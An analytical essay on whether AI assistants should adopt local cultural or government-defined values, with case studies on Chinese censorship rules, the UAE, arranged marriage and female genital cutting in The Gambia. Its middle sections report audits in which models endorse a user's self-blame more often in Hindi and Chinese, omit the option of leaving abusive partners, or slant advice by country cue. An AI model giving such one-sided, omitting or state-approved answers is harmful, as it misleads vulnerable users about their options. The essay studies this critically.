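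The Chinese rule illustrates Narayan's idea of selective labelling, in which powerful members of a culture decide which changes preserve it and which betray it. Much of the party's doctrine came from two Germans, Marx and Engels, but party leaders call its adaptation to Chinese conditions "Sinicization" and regard the result as Chinese. In the 1970s the party campaigned against Confucius as a defender of a slave-owning order, but Xi Jinping has since praised him as part of the nation's heritage. The party presented each of these major changes as being in China's interest.

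In 2013 an internal Chinese Communist Party directive known as Document No. 9 warned officials against the promotion of constitutional democracy and "universal values", which it treated as Western ideas that threatened the party's rule. Democracy and freedom stayed on the official list of core values, so the party accepts the words but reserves the right to define them in China.

Some Chinese citizens had already claimed constitutional government as part of their own history. Charter 08, a manifesto that hundreds of intellectuals and activists first signed in 2008, opened by noting that a hundred years had passed since China's first constitution. The state imprisoned one of its drafters, the writer Liu Xiaobo, for "inciting subversion of state power". The AI rule uses almost the same words to describe one kind of content that models must not produce. A Chinese company whose assistant described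 Charter 08 as an expression of Chinese values would be taking a serious risk.

Narayan argues that an idea's foreign origin does not make it foreign forever, and a defender of the party could use her argument to claim Marx for China. The defender would be right, but the same reasoning lets Liu claim constitutional democracy. The difference between the two claims is that the party had the power to imprison Liu.

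The official values may be popular despite the selective labelling. Most people in China probably like harmony and prosperity, as most people do elsewhere, and many may prefer the party's reading of democracy to Liu's. But the rule would still apply if they did not. An assistant that follows it gives users the views the party has approved, and they cannot tell from its answers how many people agree.

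### The case for letting governments decide

The argument for letting governments decide is much stronger than the clearest cases discussed so far suggest, partly because those cases are authoritarian. It starts with the fact that laws are binding. Germany prohibits Holocaust denial, and a company that operates there has to comply whether or not its staff support the ban. A company that obeyed only the laws it approved of would be placing itself above every legislature in the world. Compliance also protects users, because an assistant that ignores local law may help them commit an offence without their realising it.

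The argument from elections is stronger, and Narayan's critique barely affects it. She shows that members of a culture disagree about its values, but parliaments exist because people disagree. A legislature that votes 55 to 45 for a restriction has to claim only that it followed a procedure both sides accept and that the losing side can try again, not that the restriction expresses the nation's essence. An elected government can therefore make rules for an assistant without relying on a package picture of culture. Annotators, advisers and survey researchers have no comparable authority.

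If Indonesia's government does not decide how an assistant handles disputed questions in Indonesia, the decision falls to the company that built the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI accepts that intelligence alone cannot settle ethical trade-offs and that somebody has to make value judgements. The company takes public feedback into account, so an Indonesian who objects to one of those judgements can send in a comment, but she has no vote on the decision.

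Americans have more influence. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July, directed at companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in reply to factual questions. Calvert considers the premise speculative. Still, if the American government may set terms for these models, it is hard to see why an elected government in Jakarta or Santiago may not. Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights supports this point by giving all peoples the right to freely determine their political status and pursue their own cultural development.

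An elected government may not want to specify values. In November 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with Chile that covers the use of AI in public administration, training for civil servants and help for local startups. OpenAI describes these as Chile's own ambitions for AI. The US Department of Commerce supports the partnership through an export programme.

The argument has limits even in a democracy. Winning an election gives a government authority to make laws, but it does not make the government a reliable source on what people value. A parliament can prohibit an assistant from helping someone buy alcohol, but it cannot make the person asking disapprove of drinking. A legislature has the authority to issue an instruction that says "the law forbids this," but "people here do not want this" is a factual claim that surveys can test and individuals can deny.

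Elected governments also rely on spokespeople for communities. After the Shahbano judgment, many conservative Muslim leaders in India demanded that Parliament undo it, and in 1986 Parliament passed a law that appeared to limit a divorced Muslim woman's claim on her former husband to a short period. Legislators had in effect accepted those leaders as speaking for Indian Muslims, although some Muslims opposed the change, including a government minister who resigned. Opponents could keep contradicting those leaders, however, and in 2001 the Supreme Court interpreted the law in a way that restored much of the protection. This took fifteen years and required courts that could rule against the government.

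### Where nobody can vote the spokesperson out

The UAE lacks most of those means of correction. Computer Weekly reports that Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, ranked the country among the worst in the world. DW's *Gulf states spending big on AI* describes the Gulf states as essentially led by royal families who tolerate little dissent and no political opposition. The AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* adds that the state restricts trade unions and runs its AI strategy as centrally as the rest of the economy. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, nevertheless described the deal as part of an effort "rooted in democratic values".

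The argument from elections has no force here. The argument from law has some, because OpenAI must obey Emirati law or leave, but it explains only what the company has to do. Giving ChatGPT the monarchy's political line would not remove the worry about rule by a foreign company, because ChatGPT would still come from an American company, now working with a government that residents cannot remove either. The right to self-determination belongs to peoples. A government can exercise it on their behalf, but a ruler who claims it against his own critics has to explain how he knows that the people support him.

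A defender could answer that elections are only one way to win consent. Gulf rulers consult notable families and may well be popular, and an American company that listened only to elected governments would be applying an American test of legitimacy, much as colonial officials ranked the peoples they ruled. This popularity may be real, but where criticising the ruler is dangerous, people's silence is poor evidence of it, just as surveys make a country look more united than it is when respondents are afraid. Most UAE residents are foreign citizens, so it is also unclear whose consent would make a set of values local.

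The charge of arrogance deserves more weight, and OpenAI could avoid much of it without deciding which governments are legitimate. It could obey any government's ban, tell users the law is the reason, and decline every government's request to present official opinion as fact. Its consumer policy already comes close to this. In Albergotti's example, someone who asks about gay rights learns that the state forbids the subject, without being falsely told that everyone around her agrees with the ban. A state-run version that simply told her Emiratis reject homosexuality would be making a claim about her neighbours and perhaps about her.

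Albergotti doubts that governments will control AI as well as they controlled social media. Models are somewhat unpredictable, users find ways around restrictions, and dissidents can share open models small enough to run on a phone. These limits on control will help people who already distrust the official assistant enough to look for another one, but a clerk who gets fluent answers in his own dialect from his ministry's assistant may see no reason to look.

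## How can a local default silence people who disagree with it?

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she must marry the man her family has chosen. He is educated and financially secure, but she feels nothing for him, and her parents say love comes after the wedding. If the developer has told the assistant that people in her country value family harmony, it will probably advise her to give him time and trust her parents' judgement. That advice may suit many women there. But if the assistant never mentions that other women in her country refuse such matches, or accept them on conditions, she may think she is the only one with doubts.

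A local default can make the view of someone who disagrees with it harder to find and voice, and it can give her relatives something to quote against her. But an assistant cannot stop her from speaking, as a censor could.

### More than two answers

Public arguments about arranged marriage tend to set tradition against free choice. Deveaux (2006), in *Gender and Justice in Multicultural Liberal States*, describes a British debate in which this contrast did damage. In 1998 Rukhsana Naz, a 19-year-old British Pakistani who had been forced to marry at 15, was murdered by her mother and brother after she became pregnant by her boyfriend. One newspaper columnist wanted the government to ban arranged marriage. The Home Office set up a working group, which in its 2000 report sharply distinguished forced marriage, which lacks the consent of one or both parties, from arranged marriage, which the group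 wanted people to respect. Estimates at the time were that 10,000 arranged marriages took place in Britain each year, of which as many as a tenth may have been forced.

Officials wanted a firm line between forced marriages and all others because they needed the cooperation of community leaders. Women's groups could use it to insist that nobody may force a woman to marry, and more traditional organisations could use it to reassure the public about the other marriages. Deveaux thinks it obscured many cases in between. A woman may say yes because she fears her parents will otherwise disown her, and a test based only on consent doesn't distinguish her from a woman who is happy with the match.

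Women's own responses were far more varied. Some refused and chose their own partners. Others insisted on finishing university first, or placed their own advertisements for husbands in Indian immigrant newspapers, which kept the custom but gave them more control over it. The Muslim Women's Helpline in London supported arranged introductions and held that Islam gives every adult the right to choose. Deveaux also draws on Narayan's account of "bargaining with patriarchy", in which educated, upper-class Indian women often have misgivings about arranged marriages but accept them under heavy family pressure, aware of what they gain and give up. Deveaux doubts Narayan's claim that agency is compatible with serious coercion, but agrees that women under pressure still make choices that others should take seriously.

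The woman asking the assistant could hold any of these views. She might want her parents to find her a husband, just not this one, in which case advice to follow her heart would be hardly more useful to her than advice to obey them.

### Dissent inside a group

Political philosophers have long discussed how protecting a group can harm some of its members. Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), distinguished between external protections and internal restrictions. External protections, such as language rights, shield a minority from the majority's decisions. A group imposes internal restrictions, such as punishments for leaving the faith, to keep its own members from questioning its customs. Kymlicka defended many external protections but held that a liberal state cannot let a group restrict its members' basic liberties on the grounds that a tradition is sacred.

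An instruction to respect family harmony can protect Indonesians from advice based on American norms, but it can also put pressure on an Indonesian daughter who wants to refuse a marriage her family wants. Developers have to check how the assistant answers people who disagree with the instruction, because they cannot see this effect by reading the instruction alone.

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar described what she called the paradox of multicultural vulnerability. When a state lets a religious community run its own marriage and divorce law, the community gains independence, but women inside it may lose property or the ability to leave a marriage. Because taking all such authority away from the community would make women choose between their culture and their rights, Shachar proposed dividing it between the state and the community. The parallel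 with AI is partial, since an assistant cannot grant or refuse a divorce. But a company that lets a community's leaders decide what its assistant tells people about marriage strengthens those leaders against members who disagree.

In *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994), Leslie Green argued that groups claiming protection from a majority must also respect the rights of the minorities within them. He rejected the common reply that unhappy members can leave, because leaving a religion or a culture is so hard that having the option does not excuse mistreating those who stay.

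Many dissenters want to stay in their communities. Madhavi Sunder's *Cultural Dissent* (2001) defines cultural dissent as challenges by individuals within a community to broaden the traditional terms of membership. Her examples include Irish-Americans who want to march in a St Patrick's Day parade as both Irish and gay. She argues that American law tends to treat a culture as something to keep distinct, and so helps leaders exclude members who want to change it.

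One of Sunder's main cases is *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), in which the US Supreme Court sided with the Scouts after they expelled a gay Scout leader. According to UC Davis' *Law Should Protect Dissent Within Cultural Groups*, she criticised the court for relying on a 22-year-old memo and the leaders' legal briefs, even though current members and sponsoring groups had filed briefs supporting gay membership.

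Sunder warns that people can cross cultural boundaries more easily than legal ones. A local default falls somewhere between the two because it lacks the force of law but is harder to change than a relative's opinion. The woman may be able to persuade her aunt, but an instruction in a system prompt stays the same until the developer changes it.

### Guessing her values from her language or country

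The woman has not told the assistant what she believes, so a localized system has to infer it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested how such cues change advice. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, one of them almost exactly this woman's. The models received each one in the local language of nine countries, then in that language with a sentence such as "I am from India" added, and then in English with the same sentence. An English version without a country served as the American baseline. Two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). These are the averages over all ten dilemmas and all three assistants:

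| Country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
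| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

The American baseline was 4.23. Naming the country without changing the language made the advice more collectivist for seven of the nine countries. A Nigerian who added "I am from Nigeria" to an English question received advice 0.4 points more collectivist than one who left it out.

Language was a less consistent cue. When the prompts in both languages named the country, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. If a language were a reliable sign of its speakers' values, the three assistants would probably have shifted in the same direction. The differences are small, though, and the study used machine translation and AI raters that agreed only moderately with each other.

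Nearly all the averages were above 3, the balanced point, and on arranged marriage all three assistants strongly supported the user's own wishes. So an ordinary assistant is currently more likely to tell the woman that the choice is hers than that she must obey. Jeripity Venkata counts this as misalignment, because the advice on arranged marriage averaged about 1.8 points above his survey-based estimate of local values. That estimate uses national attitudes to divorce as a stand-in for attitudes to arranged marriage. For Nigeria it is 1.00, which he calls the floor of the survey's scale. It could be accurate only if every Nigerian surveyed had given the most collectivist answer. A developer who tried to close the gap would be teaching the assistant to side with the woman's family, using a figure that doesn't account for Nigerians who agree with her.

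Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, found larger differences between languages in a case closer to abuse. In their prompts, a woman has refused to let her boyfriend track her phone, but now blames herself and asks for help writing an apology that promises to do what he says. The researchers sent eight versions of this request, in nine languages, to seven systems, seven times each, and collected 3,528 replies. The prompts named no country, so language was the only clue to where the woman lived.

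GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. Across all seven systems, 79 percent of English replies declined outright, compared with 54 percent in Hindi and 43 percent in Chinese. Among the five systems whose responses varied by language, 49 percent of Hindi and Chinese replies endorsed the woman's self-blame or described the tracking as devotion, compared with 10 percent of English replies. Human coders did not separately check this last measure.

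The pattern does not fit the idea that models simply do worse in languages with less training text. Chinese is among the best represented languages but had the lowest refusal rate, while Catalan did better than Spanish despite having less training text. The drop in Chinese was steepest for the two systems developed in China. The results cannot show whether the models had absorbed attitudes common in Chinese and Hindi text or had weaker safety training in those languages, but the effect on a woman writing in Hindi is the same either way.

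Audits of other subjects give mixed results:

- Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages. Most models endorsed the restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. These scenarios concern states and not families.
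- *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared what models report about gender when asked directly with the media content they generate. The tilt towards men in generated content was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba than in English prompts that named India or Nigeria, but there was no effect in Hausa.
- *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that switching from English to French, Russian or Chinese hardly changed models' positions on disputes between countries.

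A developer who tests a local version only in English could miss what its users will read, though some contested answers may not change with the language.

Language is also a poor guide to the law that applies to her. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) put 60 questions about public rules and services to seven models in two languages, without naming a country, and found that the language influenced which country's rules the models described. Suppose the woman writes in Hindi from Leicester. A reply that assumes she is in India may leave out that an English court can annul a marriage made under duress, and that since a 1982 case the threat of social ostracism can count as duress. She would then not learn that she has a legal argument against her family's pressure.

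### Leaving out the other answers

A reply can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. If the assistant explains why parents take an interest in marriage, how couples grow to love each other and how to raise concerns politely, the woman may not notice that it never mentioned the option of refusing.

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, measured a related omission by comparing advice from four small or inexpensive models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts in Reddit's relationship advice forum. On 153 posts, at least 70 percent of the substantial comments used language about leaving, often because of abuse or threats to the poster's safety. The models recommended leaving about half as often as the commenters did. They often used the same terms, such as "red flags", but tended to follow them with reassurance or suggestions for reflection, while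 the commenters told the poster to leave.

Van Nuenen acknowledges that the forum is an extreme standard. Its members vote for blunt advice and assume that the person asking has money and somewhere to go. A woman who depends on her parents may have neither, but it could still help her to know that refusing is possible and what the consequences might be. Van Nuenen did not test localized systems, so his results show only that assistants can identify a problem without mentioning the most drastic response to it. An instruction to protect family harmony would probably strengthen that tendency.

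### Describing her view as foreign

The assistant might mention that a woman can refuse a marriage but present refusal as foreign, explaining that Western women choose their own husbands whereas in her culture marriage joins two families. This repeats the charge of "Westernization" in a friendlier tone. It also leaves out the arguments most likely to persuade her family. A Muslim father will find it easier to dismiss a point about Western individualism than the point that Islam requires a bride's consent, which the Muslim Women's Helpline made to British families.

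*Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (2025) simulates social media users debating whether a girl should honour her family's wishes about marriage even if she does not want to marry. A traditionalist argues that "in our culture, family is at the center of everything we do", while a critic speaks of the unhappiness of girls whose families force them to marry. Only the traditionalist appeals to their culture. The critic could have done so too, like the Indian lesbians Sunder mentions, who reject the label "Western" and assert their sexuality as Indians.

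A few simulated posts cannot show how often assistants present dissent this way. None of the audits described here counted it, so the claim of harm still rests on argument. Researchers could easily measure it by asking models who in a country holds a given view.

### Having to declare disagreement

The woman can usually get a different answer by saying that she disagrees with her family and wants help refusing. But she must already know what she wants, even though she may have asked because she was unsure. She must also put her disagreement in writing, whereas a woman who agrees with the default never has to explain herself.

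A user who disagrees with the local default may also have to counteract the effect of something she mentioned in passing. In Jeripity Venkata's study, a single sentence about where the user came from was enough to change the advice. Stating her views may not always help, as a small experiment by Zhong and colleagues suggests. Adding a few of a respondent's own opinions made GPT-5.1's answers more typical of the person's group.

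Developers can steer models much more reliably. Samway and colleagues used the system prompt to assign models one of two personas, a defender of individual rights or a defender of government authority. In English, average support for restricting rights differed by 3.1 points on a five-point scale between the two personas. Claude Sonnet 4 was the hardest to steer, and its responses still opposed most restrictions when it was assigned the government authority persona. The researchers did not test whether users could override the assigned persona by objecting to it. If they could not, declaring their disagreement would bring them little benefit and some disadvantage.

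### Hearing one answer from everyone

Suppose 30 percent of the people the woman might consult think a daughter may refuse. If she asks ten of them separately, the chance that nobody supports her is less than 3 percent. If all ten first ask the same assistant and pass on its advice, she will hear one opinion ten times and may take it for general agreement. The 30 percent who disagree with that advice may each conclude that they are alone and keep quiet.

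Models could contribute to this silencing even in texts that give no advice. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) found that when models wrote open-ended texts about South Asian people, such as to-do lists, they tended to praise marriage and use negative terms for single life, especially for women. Aindriya Barua told BehanBox that long exposure to online abuse has made people indifferent to those it targets, and recalled commenters who laughed at poor Dalits hurt by a beef ban. This is an activist's observation about hate speech, and a polite assistant may have a much weaker effect.

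No study described here has measured whether repeated advice from an assistant changes what people believe their neighbours think. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about human rights, cites a finding that only 1.2 percent of user chats seek advice, which is some reason to expect a small effect. But people decide whom to marry only once or twice, so even a few conversations could matter a great deal to such a decision.

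### When someone else reads her phone

The best argument for a cautious default is that the woman may not be the only reader. A brother who checks her phone and finds a plan for refusing the match could take the phone away or have the wedding brought forward. The assistant cannot tell who else will see its reply, so a developer might prefer a reply that would do little harm if someone else read it.

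The same problem complicates the results of Chang and colleagues, who treat declining to write the apology as protective. A woman who plans to calm a frightening partner tonight and leave next week may need that letter. The researchers acknowledge that they did not formally consult survivors.

However, the assistant can be cautious without taking the family's side. A brother who finds a reply telling daughters to trust their parents can use that against his sister too. A national default also withholds information from women whose phones are private, because living in a country doesn't show that anyone is watching a particular user. And a woman under surveillance is the least able to write that she disagrees, so a system that gives other answers only to users who say they disagree fails her most.

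People who fear surveillance may also fear that information is being withheld from them. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried both about their privacy and that the systems might censor information on abortion and contraception in some states. Their situation differs from that of a woman facing an arranged marriage, but their concerns do not support the idea that anxious users want to be told less.

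### Other places to ask

The woman can also ask a different assistant, write in English or ring a helpline. In Chang and colleagues' test, switching to one of the two systems that always declined would have changed the answer in any of the nine languages. Green's point about the difficulty of leaving a culture has little force here, because closing an app takes almost no effort. For a confident woman who speaks two languages and has sympathetic friends, a one-sided local assistant may only be irritating.

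These alternatives help only if she suspects the first answer was partial, and some are fragile. Deveaux reports that the Muslim Women's Helpline lost two Home Office grants around the time the government was consulting women's groups on forced marriage.

The audits measure replies but did not track whether women who read them dropped an objection or accepted a man they would have refused. Participants in the American study of reproductive health frequently made health decisions based solely on what a chatbot had told them, which is indirect evidence that such replies can matter.

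## When does respect for a culture become approval of a harmful practice?

Many arranged marriages are happy, so an assistant can explain the custom sympathetically with little harm if it mentions that some people refuse. Female genital cutting is a harder case because it injures girls. It means removing some or all of a girl's external genitals, or injuring them in other ways, for non-medical reasons. UN agencies call it female genital mutilation, but some women who have undergone it dislike being called mutilated. An assistant can use the user's term without taking a position on the practice.

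An assistant with instructions to respect local values could do five different things with a practice like this:

| What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|
| Describes it | Reports how many Gambian women have undergone cutting and what it does to their health |
| Explains the reasons for it | Tells a student why many Gambian parents see it as a religious duty |
| Advises someone living under it | Helps a mother who does not want her baby cut to answer her mother-in-law |
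| Endorses it | Tells a father that it is a valuable tradition and right for his daughter |
| Helps carry it out | Finds a cutter, or suggests how to hide the visit from the police |

Respect for a culture is a good reason for an AI system to describe a practice such as female genital cutting accurately, explain it fairly and give advice that takes the user's family seriously. It does not justify endorsing the practice or helping with it, because whether a girl should be cut depends on what cutting does to her.

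A small change of wording can turn an assistant's explanation of female genital cutting into an endorsement. An assistant that writes "Islam requires it" instead of "Many parents believe that Islam requires it" has taken a side in a dispute among Muslims. People who oppose cutting need the explanation as much as anyone, since they have to persuade parents who believe in it.

The line between advising and helping is harder to draw. Suppose a father says he will have his daughter cut regardless and asks how to make it safer. Sterile instruments might prevent an infection, but explaining how to prepare them would help him injure her. The heads of six UN agencies, in UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026), warned against "dangerous arguments" that cutting is acceptable when health workers do it. An assistant could decline to give instructions and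 still tell him how cutting can kill a girl and which signs mean she needs a hospital at once. If she is already bleeding, the assistant should help him get her treated before discussing the practice.

Helping a Gambian lawyer argue that the country should legalize female genital cutting is a different case. The lawyer is taking part in a court case, and the assistant can help without presenting the argument as its own view. The Oversight Board has criticised refusals to write protest flyers, and refusing to help the lawyer would be similar.

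### How many people want cutting to end

An assistant that endorsed female genital cutting out of respect for local values would be assuming that local people value it, but UNICEF's surveys suggest that most do not. According to UNICEF's *Over 230 million girls and women alive today*, around 400 million people in the practising countries of Africa and the Middle East, two-thirds of the population, oppose it. The UN agencies' statement of February 2026 put the share at "nearly two-thirds".

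That share seems to have changed little in ten years. UNICEF's *Majority of men and women oppose Female Genital Mutilation* (2016) reported that 67 percent of girls and women and 63 percent of boys and men wanted the practice to end in their communities. In that time, girls' risk of being cut fell faster than before, which suggests more families have been acting on an opinion they already held. The 2016 release noted that people often hide their wish to end cutting.

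Women as well as men keep female genital mutilation going. UNICEF's *Engaging Boys and Men to End Female Genital Mutilation* (2023) found that, in most countries with data, men who lived with someone who had been cut were at least as likely to oppose the practice as women who had been cut.

The two-thirds figure covers whole populations, however, and some of these people belong to communities that never practised cutting. It is a poor guide to opinion in The Gambia, where nearly three-quarters of women aged 15 to 49 have undergone it. DHS Program's *Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting (FGM/C) in The Gambia* summarizes two national surveys, and its figures cover women who had heard of the practice:

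| Women who thought cutting should continue | 2013 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 65% | 46% |
| Women who had undergone it | 84% | 61% |
| Women who had not | 5% | 5% |

Most Gambian women who had undergone genital cutting still supported it in 2020, so a developer would be wrong to assume that Gambians share the wider region's opinion. Calling cutting a Gambian value would also be wrong, since fewer than half of all women wanted it to continue, and the share of women who had been cut ranged from 48 percent in the capital, Banjul, to 97 percent in Basse in the east. Support had also fallen, and the whole drop occurred among women who had undergone cutting, the group that defenders of the tradition would be most likely to cite.

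Some of that drop may be due to the law, which changed between the two surveys. A street vendor who told the Associated Press that Gambians must follow their ancestors would speak only anonymously, for fear of punishment. The Point's *From the TRRC to the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that women who publicly describe their own cutting have faced hostility, intimidation and ridicule. People on both sides have reasons to keep quiet, so it is hard to say how far the true figure is from 46 percent.

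### The fight over the Gambian ban

The Gambia banned female genital cutting in 2015 under the dictator Yahya Jammeh, who called the practice outdated and not required by Islam (EWN, *Gambia top court hears case to overturn female genital mutilation ban*, 2025). The authorities have enforced the ban poorly. When a court first convicted and fined cutters, a prominent imam paid the fine, which helped start a campaign to repeal the ban.

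Almameh Gibba, a member of parliament, introduced a repeal bill, which reached the National Assembly in 2024. Opponents brought survivors to testify, ran radio programmes and obtained a ruling from Al-Azhar University in Cairo, a leading centre of Islamic learning, that Islam does not require cutting. Lawmakers rejected the bill in July 2024.

Gibba and seven other plaintiffs then went to the Supreme Court, claiming that the ban violates their constitutional rights to culture and religion. The plaintiffs include the Women's Association for Islamic Solidarity and a group called Gambian Women Are Free to Choose, according to The Standard's *Court gives plaintiffs who want decriminalisation of FGM time to get lawyers*. One witness, Mariama Njie, told the judges that cutting belongs to Gambian culture and religion (allAfrica, *Female Circumcision Is Part of Our Culture, Religion, Witness Tells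 Supreme Court*, 2025). Njie had undergone it as a child and later practised it for more than 15 years, until it became illegal.

allAfrica's *West Africa*, a commentary by a Human Rights Watch researcher, describes the testimony of a Muslim leader. Asked about two babies who had died after being cut, he called it God's will. He also said that cutting reduces women's sexual desire, "which could be a problem for men". An assistant that explained the practice only as faith and heritage would leave out this reason, which one of its defenders gave under oath.

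The state answered with medical evidence. In July 2026, the chief medical director of the main teaching hospital told the court about infections, complications in childbirth and maternal deaths, according to The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026). The court was still weighing the case when Associated Press' *Meet Gambia’s fathers fighting against female genital cutting* described more than 30 clubs in which Gambian men campaign against the practice. One of the men, Adama Baldeh, at first refused to believe warnings about it. He changed his mind when his daughter, who had been cut at three weeks old, began to menstruate and needed emergency treatment every month.

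Jobarteh (2026), in *Law, Culture, and Social Change*, describes Gambians as divided between those who defend cutting as culture or religion and those who defend the ban as a protection of women's rights. An instruction to follow Gambian values would therefore not settle what an assistant should say to a father like Baldeh, and a developer who added "such as female circumcision" to that instruction would be siding with the plaintiffs.

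### Wong on culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), an article about the ethics and governance of AI, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warned that people with bad intentions can use respect for culture to disregard an ethical value, or even to justify violating it. They can claim that the local culture lacks the value, for example that people there do not care about privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, for example that state intervention is good. A government that wanted to persuade its public to accept AI surveillance could make either claim.

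Evidence can refute the claim that a culture lacks a value. The survivors of cutting who testified in parliament, for example, contradict the idea that Gambians have no notion of a girl's right to an uninjured body. The claim that a culture holds a conflicting value is often true, and many Gambians sincerely believe that cutting is a religious duty. But to justify cutting on that basis, a defender also has to argue that this belief should outweigh the injury to a girl who may not share it. The number of believers does not settle that question, because the girl is the one who has to live with the injury.

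Wong's "malignant actors" may use tradition as an excuse, but the vendor in Serrekunda seems to mean what he says. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat every appeal to tradition as a pretext. It can still ask whether the argument is sound.

One response to these excuses is to govern AI by human rights, which are meant to apply everywhere. Wong argues that supporters of this approach have neglected culture, and that without an account of what culture may and may not justify, the approach is incomplete and may be hard to apply outside the West.

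The campaign against female genital cutting supports the practical reason for arguing from within a tradition. allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) cites a UN programme's finding that cutting declines most sharply where communities discuss it and then publicly commit to giving it up. The same article reports that Islamic scholars in Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia jointly ruled in 2025 that Islam does not require it. A Gambian father will probably listen to Al-Azhar before a UN agency. But cutting would be just as dangerous to his daughter if Al-Azhar had ruled in favour of it. Arguments from within a tradition can persuade its members, but they cannot be the only reason for protecting her.

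### Okin's case against deference

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin gave the best-known warning against deferring to cultures in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She was replying to philosophers like Kymlicka, who defend special rights for minority groups. Okin argued that most cultures closely regulate sex, marriage and children, and that their rules tend to give men control over women. A right that protects a group's way of life is therefore likely to protect that control too. Men exercise it mostly inside the home, where defenders of group rights seldom looked.

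In one of her examples, the French government quietly allowed immigrant men to bring several wives into the country in the 1980s. Journalists later interviewed some of these wives, who said polygamy had been barely tolerable in their countries of origin and was unbearable in France, where it meant crowding into small flats. Officials could have learned this earlier if they had asked the women.

Okin recommended including women, especially young women, in any negotiation over a group's rights, because older women often have a stake in enforcing its rules. This fits The Gambia, where grandmothers and mothers passed the cutter's trade to Njie. Okin also wrote that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out and they joined a less sexist majority, although she preferred that the culture reform itself.

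### Volpp's reply and "death by culture"

The legal scholar Leti Volpp replied in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism* (2001) that this framing treats minority women as victims of their cultures, whom the surrounding society might free. It draws attention away from sexism in the majority and from other forces that shape these women's lives, such as racism, poverty and immigration law. It also tends to overlook women who fight sexism within their own communities and want to stay in them.

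Volpp showed in *Blaming Culture for Bad Behavior* (2000) that people use culture as an explanation unevenly. She compared American cases in which adolescent girls married or had relationships with older men. Commentators tended to blame culture when the families were immigrants, but saw similar behavior by white Americans as individual misconduct.

Narayan calls the extreme form of this habit "death by culture". The third chapter of *Dislocating Cultures* compares dowry murders in India, in which a husband or his relatives kill a wife after demanding more money or goods from her family, with killings of American women by their partners. She put the numbers at roughly 5,000 a year in India and 1,400 in the United States. India then had three to four times as many people, so the rates were about the same. Yet Americans had heard of dowry murder as an Indian practice, and few thought of partner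 killings in the United States as products of American culture.

Many dowry murderers burn their victims, which adds to the impression by reminding outsiders of sati and suggesting a religious meaning. Narayan's explanation is that many Indian kitchens had kerosene stoves, so a burning could pass for an accident and destroy the evidence. American men who kill their wives more often use guns, and hardly anyone uses Christianity to explain that.

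These replies do not refute Okin. She acknowledged that Western societies discriminate against women too, and societies are unlikely to do so equally. The replies also leave room for cultural explanations. The custom of dowry is part of why dowry murders happen, just as the availability of guns is part of why killings happen in the United States. Volpp and Narayan object to using culture to explain harm in foreign cultures but not in one's own.

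Dowry murder is a crime that most Indians condemn and few defend as tradition, whereas many people cut girls because it is the custom. An assistant can therefore call cutting a customary practice without making the mistake Narayan describes. It would make that mistake if it attributed a husband's violence in Delhi to Indian culture and the same violence in Denver to alcohol. Developers can test for this by changing only the city in a question and comparing the assistant's explanations.

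### Prisoners and dupes of patriarchy

Both Okin's argument and the replies leave open what to think of women who choose a contested practice. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Narayan criticises two figures that Westerners use to make sense of these women, both of which make it seem unnecessary to ask for their reasons. The "prisoner of patriarchy" submits to a practice only because others force her. The "dupe of patriarchy" accepts it because she has absorbed her culture's values so completely that she cannot question them.

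Narayan's main counterexample is the veiled Muslim women of the Pirzada community in Delhi. They complained that the veil was uncomfortable and made it hard to get around. They also took some pride in it, and they knew that giving it up could damage their families' standing and their daughters' chances of marriage. Narayan describes their choice as a bundle of things they want and things they don't, which they have to accept or reject as a whole. Women elsewhere make similar bargains when they diet or wear make-up to be taken seriously at work. Narayan concludes that the state should normally respect an adult's choice, even one made under heavy pressure, unless someone has outright coerced her.

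Fuambai Ahmadu, an anthropologist who grew up partly in the United States, went to Sierra Leone as an adult to undergo initiation, including genital excision, and has since defended the practice. One can think women like her are wrong, but it is hard to call them prisoners or dupes. An assistant advising an adult in Ahmadu's position should give her the medical and legal facts and respond to her reasons.

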